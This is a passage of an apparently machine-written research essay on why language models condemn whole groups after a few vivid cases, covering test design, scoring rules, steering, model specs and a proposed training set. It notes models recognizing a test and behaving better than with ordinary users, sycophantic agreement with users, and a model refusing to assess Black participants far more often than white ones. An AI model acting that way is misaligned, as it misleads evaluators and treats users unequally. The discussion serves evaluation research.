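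A user who pastes in a story about a criminal priest may seem to want the clergy condemned. Oh and Demberg note that training models to match users' beliefs can lead them to favor appealing answers over true ones. A harsh verdict could therefore reflect the user's apparent opinion rather than a mistake about priests.

In the main version of the test, the user should express no opinion, but choosing a shocking article can imply one. To avoid this, researchers could tell the model that a program picked the article, or let the model find it among search results. They could then add versions in which the user is outraged by the group or defends it. If the model's verdict changes with the user's opinion but its prevalence estimate doesn't, the model is probably just agreeing with the user. If the shocking story has the same effect whoever presents it, agreement with the user is a poor explanation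 for that effect.

### Models that recognize the test

Newer models may also have seen the questions in training if a test uses a fixed set of cases, as 66 of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' review did. New stories about invented groups avoid this problem, but a lurid crime followed by a precise percentage still looks like a psychology experiment, and a model might answer it more carefully than it would answer an ordinary user.

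Snoswell and colleagues raise the related objection that nearly all existing tests pick out the morally relevant facts for the model. Real users seldom do that. A disguised version of the test could give the model a folder of articles, with the audit on one page and the theft on another, and ask it to draft a newsletter about the city's couriers. A judge would check the draft for prevalence claims and verdicts.

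If a model did well on the direct questions but condemned the couriers in the newsletter, it might have recognized the direct questions as a test, or it might have overlooked the audit in the folder. Researchers could tell these apart by pointing out the audit in some newsletter requests and saying in others that the request is a test of bias. If only telling the model that the request was a test made the newsletter fairer, the model's good answers to the direct questions would be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary users.

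## What can prompting and training do about it?

No one seems to have published a prompt or training method for stopping models from condemning a whole group because of a few extreme examples. Researchers have tried remedies for related problems, such as poor probability estimates and stereotyping. These often improve what they target but not the decisions that depend on it. In one experiment, a model learned to estimate probabilities much more accurately but made only slightly better decisions when asked in a separate conversation. Similarly, a model could learn how few priests commit crimes and still condemn the clergy.

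### Changing the prompt

The cheapest remedy is to present the numbers in a form that is easier to use. In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage recommended natural frequencies, which are counts of cases instead of percentages. Suppose 1% of a profession's members are offenders, and the news covers 50% of the offenders and 1% of the others. In natural frequencies, 100 of 10,000 members are offenders, and 50 of them are in the news. Of the other 9,900 members, 99 are in the news. The share of offenders among members in the news is

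50 / (50 + 99) ≈ 34%

The counts include the base rate, so it is hard to leave out. They also make it clear that 34% describes the news and 100 in 10,000 describes the profession. Both people and models neglect base rates less when a problem gives counts, but recent models that reason before answering already handle percentages well. Counts are therefore most likely to help small models and models that answer immediately. They can't help when nobody knows what share of offenders the news covers, and no one has tested their effect on moral verdicts.

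Another approach is to warn the model about the error. *CogBias* tested debiasing instructions on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The instructions greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list, but lowered their accuracy by 4.4% on a set of judgment problems. That set mixed base-rate problems with ones about anchoring, sunk costs and preference for the status quo, so the instructions may have had a different effect on base-rate neglect alone. Warnings about political stereotypes also had unclear benefits, since they may only have made the models' answers more varied.

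A warning can also be bad advice. One *CogBias* prompt included a warning that earlier examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance. That is true of a crime a reporter picked because it was shocking, but not of group members an inspector picked at random.

A third option is to have the model estimate how common the misconduct is before it judges the group. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that Qwen3-8B made better decisions when it had just stated the relevant probability in the same conversation, although the probability was no more accurate. The test problems did not involve morality. In Vitali and Banaji's experiments, estimating who was a pilot hardly changed how models rated Person X's statement about doctors, so an earlier estimate may have little effect on a moral judgment.

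### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Developers can also fine-tune a model on the answers of a program that applies Bayes' rule correctly, a method called Bayesian teaching. Qiu and colleagues (2026) used it to train models to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model has to infer from the user's choices how much each feature matters to them.

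The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on the Bayesian program's recommendations and another on the flights the users preferred. The program's recommendations are sometimes wrong, because a few choices don't fully reveal a user's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the resulting versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on the users' preferred flights. The original model did little better than the one in three expected from guessing.

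The comparison favors the first version, because its training rewarded agreement with the program. But its mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the version trained on true answers. The program's estimates of the user's preferences were easier to recover from the first version's internal state. When the researchers transferred these estimates to the other version, its agreement with the program rose, but not to the first version's level.

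The advantage probably comes from how much the model can learn from each training example. In the earlier example of the inspector who happens to pick a thief, the evidence supports an estimate that 25% of couriers steal. A Bayesian program gives that answer every time, but the true rate is 10% in some cities and 30% in others, so a model trained on the true rates has to see many cities before their average moves its estimate toward 25%.

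The program has to reason correctly, however. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tried Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher in two games that require asking informative questions. Llama succeeded in 0.2% of games about a hidden circuit and 7.8% of games about a person's taste in films. The models trained to imitate it still had the lowest error in predicting their teacher's moves on held-out examples, because Llama's moves were the easiest to predict. Low error therefore shows only that a model has copied its teacher well. A teacher that condemned every profession after one scandal would be easy to copy, so a model could reach low error by learning to neglect base rates.

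Neither flights nor circuits involve moral judgment, and the flight task contains no stated base rate for a vivid example to displace. Bayesian teaching is therefore a plausible but untested way to improve prevalence estimates.

### Scoring a prevalence estimate

Developers can also let a model produce its own estimates and reward the accurate ones. The reward needs to come from a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. A common one is the Brier score:

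Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. To score a prevalence estimate, researchers can pick members of the group at random and set y to 1 for each offender. If the true share of offenders is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the estimate, so the score is lowest when p equals q. Suppose 1% of couriers steal. A model that estimates 24% after reading about the stolen medicine gets an average score of 0.0628, compared with 0.0099 for a model that estimates 1%.

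Small changes to the scoring rule can train a model to give wrong estimates. If developers score the absolute difference between p and y, where lower is better, the average score is q + p(1 − 2q), which is lowest at p = 0 whenever fewer than half the members offend. If 40% of couriers steal, the correct estimate scores 0.48, while the claim that none of them steal scores 0.40. A model trained this way would learn to deny misconduct even when it is very common.

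The Brier score has a milder problem with rare offenses. If 1% of couriers steal, an estimate of 10% adds 0.0081 to the score, but an estimate of 0.1% adds only 0.00008. Both estimates are off by a factor of ten, but the penalty for the overestimate is 100 times as large, so the score does little to train a model to distinguish rare misconduct from none. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, and its penalties for the two errors are closer. With natural logarithms, it adds 0.071 for the overestimate and 0.014 for the underestimate. It also gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of 0% if even one sampled courier has stolen.

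### Better estimates, same decisions

Sun and colleagues tested whether rewarding accurate estimates also improves decisions. They divide the cost of a bad decision into two parts. Belief loss is the extra cost of acting on the model's stated probability instead of the correct one. The optimization residual is the extra cost of the model's actual decision compared with the decision its stated probability implies:

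Total = belief loss + optimization residual

In an earlier example, an institution that had a scandal had a 51% chance of tolerating misconduct. Suppose a wrongful condemnation does 7.5 units of harm and a wrongful acquittal does 2.5. The expected harm is then 0.49 × 7.5 = 3.675 for condemning the institution and 0.51 × 2.5 = 1.275 for acquitting it, a difference of 2.4.

| Model's estimate | Model's decision | Belief loss | Residual | Total |
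|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Condemn | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 51% | Condemn | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | Acquit | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |

The first model needs a better estimate. The second model's estimate is already right, but it still condemns the institution. The third model reaches the right verdict only because its two mistakes cancel out, so a test that scored only verdicts would miss both mistakes.

Sun and colleagues first applied this method to a range of models, using invented data with a known correct answer. With reasoning turned on, several leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no costly errors on the simplest problems. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time even when the prompt stated the correct probability.

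They then trained Qwen3-8B with four different rewards. The first rewarded accurate probabilities, measured by the squared error between the model's estimate and the correct one. The second rewarded good decisions. The third mixed questions about probabilities with questions about decisions. For the fourth, the model had to state a probability and then make a decision that matched it, in the same conversation. The table shows how each trained model's score differs from the original model's on a task about issuing hail warnings. The worst possible decisions score 1.

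| Reward | Belief loss | Total, asked separately | Total, asked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Good decisions | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Both, in separate questions | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| Probability, then matching decision | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Rewarding accurate probabilities greatly reduced belief loss, but most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers asked for the decision in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions a lot but barely changed the probabilities. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the decision. Training on both kinds of question separately was the only method that worked well in both formats. The results were similar for a task about patients with respiratory symptoms and for a Llama model.

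These results matter for judgments of whole groups because users rarely ask for a prevalence estimate first. They ask, for example, what to think of the police, and a model trained only to estimate accurately might answer that question as it did before the training. The evidence is indirect, since the tasks were about hail, illness and invented data. Each task also had an explicit penalty for each mistake, which a question about the police usually lacks.

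### Changing the model's internal state

Steering, the technique Wu and Shi used on Gemma, can also target a bias while a model is answering. For each kind of bias, *CogBias* compared the model's internal states under an instruction that encouraged a mental shortcut and one that discouraged it, then steered the model away from the first state.

With the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers in the judgment problems by about 28%. But the directions found from the instructions reduced bias by only 1.6% more than random directions did. A direction found for one kind of bias also worked about as well on the others. Disturbing the model in almost any direction may therefore reduce the measured bias, perhaps by making the model less responsive to the detail that triggers the bias. A model that became less responsive to everything it read would also give less weight to good evidence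 that an institution had covered up abuse.

The researchers could also tell from the model's internal state which of the two instructions it had received, with 99.8% accuracy in the judgment problems. An earlier version of this detector was also more than 99% accurate, but only because it detected the presence of a debiasing instruction. The later version was better designed because both conditions received similar instructions, but those instructions still gave opposite advice. The detector may be picking up that advice instead of the model's own tendency to follow a shortcut, so it might not catch the bias before it affects an answer.

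The side effects varied between models. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests of ability, while Qwen lost 19 points with the setting that reduced its judgment biases. When Wu and Shi tried to adjust how Gemma judged a whistleblower's motives, correcting one rating similarly made others worse. Neither study tested a way to change a verdict on a group.

### What developers say they want

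Some developers publish the values and rules they want their models to follow. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to apply the same standards in similar situations and to ignore irrelevant details, such as a student's name when grading a proof. It also told them not to avoid discussing differences between groups. In one example, a user asks for average SAT scores by ethnicity and parents' education. The approved answer gives the figures and mentions underlying factors such as socioeconomic status, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation.

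The 2025 document treated moral questions differently from factual ones, which roughly matches the difference between a group verdict and a prevalence estimate. It said the model should usually present relevant context and viewpoints on a contested moral question without taking a side, but should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. This guidance is less useful for judging a police department whose leaders hid misconduct, since the facts could justify a harsh verdict even though the case is far less clear-cut than slavery.

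OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now rests on five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and how uncertain it is. Models should still approach questions objectively by default, and should not adopt a perspective merely because they think the user wants to hear it. A model that followed that rule would not condemn the clergy just because a user chose to show it three articles about criminal priests.

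Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI removed the section on loving humanity along with other guidance on style, and he objects because he doesn't consider love of humanity a matter of style. It isn't clear that the change makes models harsher about people, and a model that loves humanity could still misjudge how many people steal.

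Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on character. It says Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, but should avoid false balance and say plainly what clear evidence shows, even if some people find it unwelcome. It describes the record of human civilization as containing much pain as well as goodness. That is a reasonable starting point for judging humanity, but it doesn't say how common cruelty or honesty is.

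These documents state aims that a model may not meet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI also says it is exploring new training methods to teach the five values, but it has not yet published the results. Arnold and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Luna declined to assess Black participants five times as often as white ones, which is hard to reconcile with applying the same standards to everyone. No published test seems to measure whether either company's document changes how its models judge groups.

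### Training character and changing the training text

A written principle affects a model only if developers use it in training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and those choices become the reward for further training. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such principles, describes how Anthropic uses a constitution to give Claude traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

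This method could teach a model to look for base rates before judging a group. But the model that chooses between answers could make the same error and reward a vivid condemnation over an accurate account. A general trait such as open-mindedness may also be too vague to help. An open-minded reader of a story about a criminal priest might become more willing to believe the worst of priests or to hear their defense.

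Experiments show that training can change a model's general attitude to people. Kumar and colleagues made models more trusting or more suspicious by changing the motives of the people in their training documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models trained on more accounts of well-behaved AI misbehaved less often, and post-training weakened this effect but did not remove it. That result concerns how a model behaves when it plays the part of an AI, so it is weak evidence of how the model would judge humanity.

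Developers might also try to correct the reporting bias in pre-training text by adding accounts of ordinary conduct, but the imbalance is very large. By Gordon and Van Durme's count, mentions of motorcycle crashes would have to increase more than 2,400-fold for each crash to get as much coverage as a plane crash. Adding documents that state the rates directly, or that explain why plane crashes get so much coverage, would take far less text. It is unknown whether a model would then use those rates when it judges a group, and Sun and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it.

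### The risk of overcorrection

The main objection to these remedies is that a model trained to be charitable may overlook real wrongdoing, and a model trained to avoid stereotypes may learn to treat accurate statistics as prejudice. Suppose developers reward accurate prevalence estimates, but their raters also take off a little for saying anything unflattering about a group. The total penalty might be

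(p − q)² + λp

where λ (lambda) is the strength of the raters' dislike. The penalty is lowest when

p = q − λ/2

or at zero, if that number is negative. With λ at 0.1, the best strategy is to subtract five percentage points from every true rate. A model would estimate that 35% of couriers steal when 40% do, which is a tolerable error. But it would also say that no teachers abuse pupils when 1% or even 4% do. A mild preference for kindness would erase exactly the kind of rare, serious misconduct that institutions most want to hide.

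Two studies provide some evidence of similar effects. Kumar and colleagues' prosocial models kept sending money to people who had returned almost nothing in ten exchanges. In Vitali and Banaji's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the lowest possible ratings to a person who used a base rate about doctors. Neither study shows that training against harsh generalizations caused the problem, because Kumar and colleagues trained their models on favorable descriptions of people, and Vitali and Banaji did not compare Claude before and after post-training.

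Malberg and colleagues' stereotyping test contains no base rates, so training a model to do well on it would likewise reward the model for ignoring both true and false differences between groups. But a model trained to use base rates everywhere might apply them to individuals whose own records make those rates irrelevant.

One reply is that developers can separate facts from values. They would score a model's prevalence estimates against records, reward accurate figures even when they are unwelcome, and leave moral verdicts open to argument. Estimates would then no longer be penalized for seeming uncharitable. A model could also report that few officers in a police department misuse force, then set out the case for and against condemning the department.

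The separation is useful but fails in several situations, such as when the records themselves are disputed. For example, a model rewarded for matching the complaints that Chicago's police investigators upheld would learn to reproduce the investigators' judgments. Developers could instead reward a range of estimates, with separate figures for complaints, upheld complaints and anonymous surveys, but they would still have to decide which sources to include.

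Definitions raise a similar problem. In the Reddit study, a looser definition of a toxic comment made the share of offending accounts about ten times as high. Choosing a definition partly means deciding how bad a comment has to be before it counts against someone, which is a moral question.

Developers also can't really avoid shaping a model's verdicts. A model has to respond when a user asks whether a company is corrupt, and raters will prefer some answers to others. If they always prefer a balanced survey of opinions, the model will learn to give one both for a company with a single dishonest clerk and for a company whose directors ordered the fraud. That answer would be too lenient for the second company, even if every figure in it were right. If Sun and colleagues' results carry over, accurate estimates would not reliably correct verdicts that other training had skewed.

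### A proposed training set

A training set could address several of these problems by pairing extreme examples with true rates and an account of how each example was found. The design below is a proposal that no one has tested.

Each item would describe a group, tell a story about one member and ask for a prevalence estimate. A program would calculate the target with Bayes' rule, so that the model imitates correct reasoning rather than another language model's habits. The table shows five versions of an item about an invented prison service. In each version, either 2% or 20% of the guards beat prisoners, and the model starts with no reason to favor either figure.

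| Story | How it was found | Audit | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard beats a prisoner | A reporter would have found one at either rate | None | 11% |
| A guard beats a prisoner | An inspector picked the guard at random | None | 18.4% |
| A guard has never beaten anyone | An inspector picked the guard at random | None | 10.1% |
| A guard beats a prisoner | A reporter would have found one at either rate | 2% | 2% |
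| A guard saves a prisoner's life | A reporter would have found one at either rate | 20% | 20% |

In the second version, for example, the probability that the higher rate is correct rises from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%, and the estimate is 0.91 × 20% + 0.09 × 2% ≈ 18.4%. The same beating should change the estimate a lot in one version and not at all in another, so a model can't do well by reacting to how horrific the story is or by ignoring stories.

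The set would need real groups as well, because a model has no existing opinion of an invented prison service. The targets for the real groups would come from records, and the prompt would state the definition of the offense and the source of the figure. Where good sources disagree, the target should be a range.

For verdicts, developers would reward a model only for putting them in the right order of harshness, as in the proposed test. A model should judge a prison service more harshly when 20% of its guards beat prisoners than when 2% do, and more harshly when its directors hid the beatings than when they reported them to the police. It should not judge the service more harshly because a reporter found a more gruesome beating, if the prompt already says how serious the beatings can be. Again, about half the items should involve groups or leaders who deserve a harsh verdict, and some should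 ask about an individual guard whose record makes the group's rate irrelevant.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that training should include separate conversations for estimates and verdicts, as well as some that ask for both. Their training sets contained between 700 and 3,000 cases, so a first attempt would not need to be large.

The biggest danger is that the model learns to recognize the format and copies any percentage attributed to an audit, even a false one, without learning to check how a story was selected. Some items should contain an audit by an organization with an obvious reason to lie. Others should leave out how the story was found, so that a good answer has to include a question about it. The final test should look nothing like the training set. Researchers could use the newsletter task and compare the model's drafts with those of a copy trained on the same stories without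 the rates.
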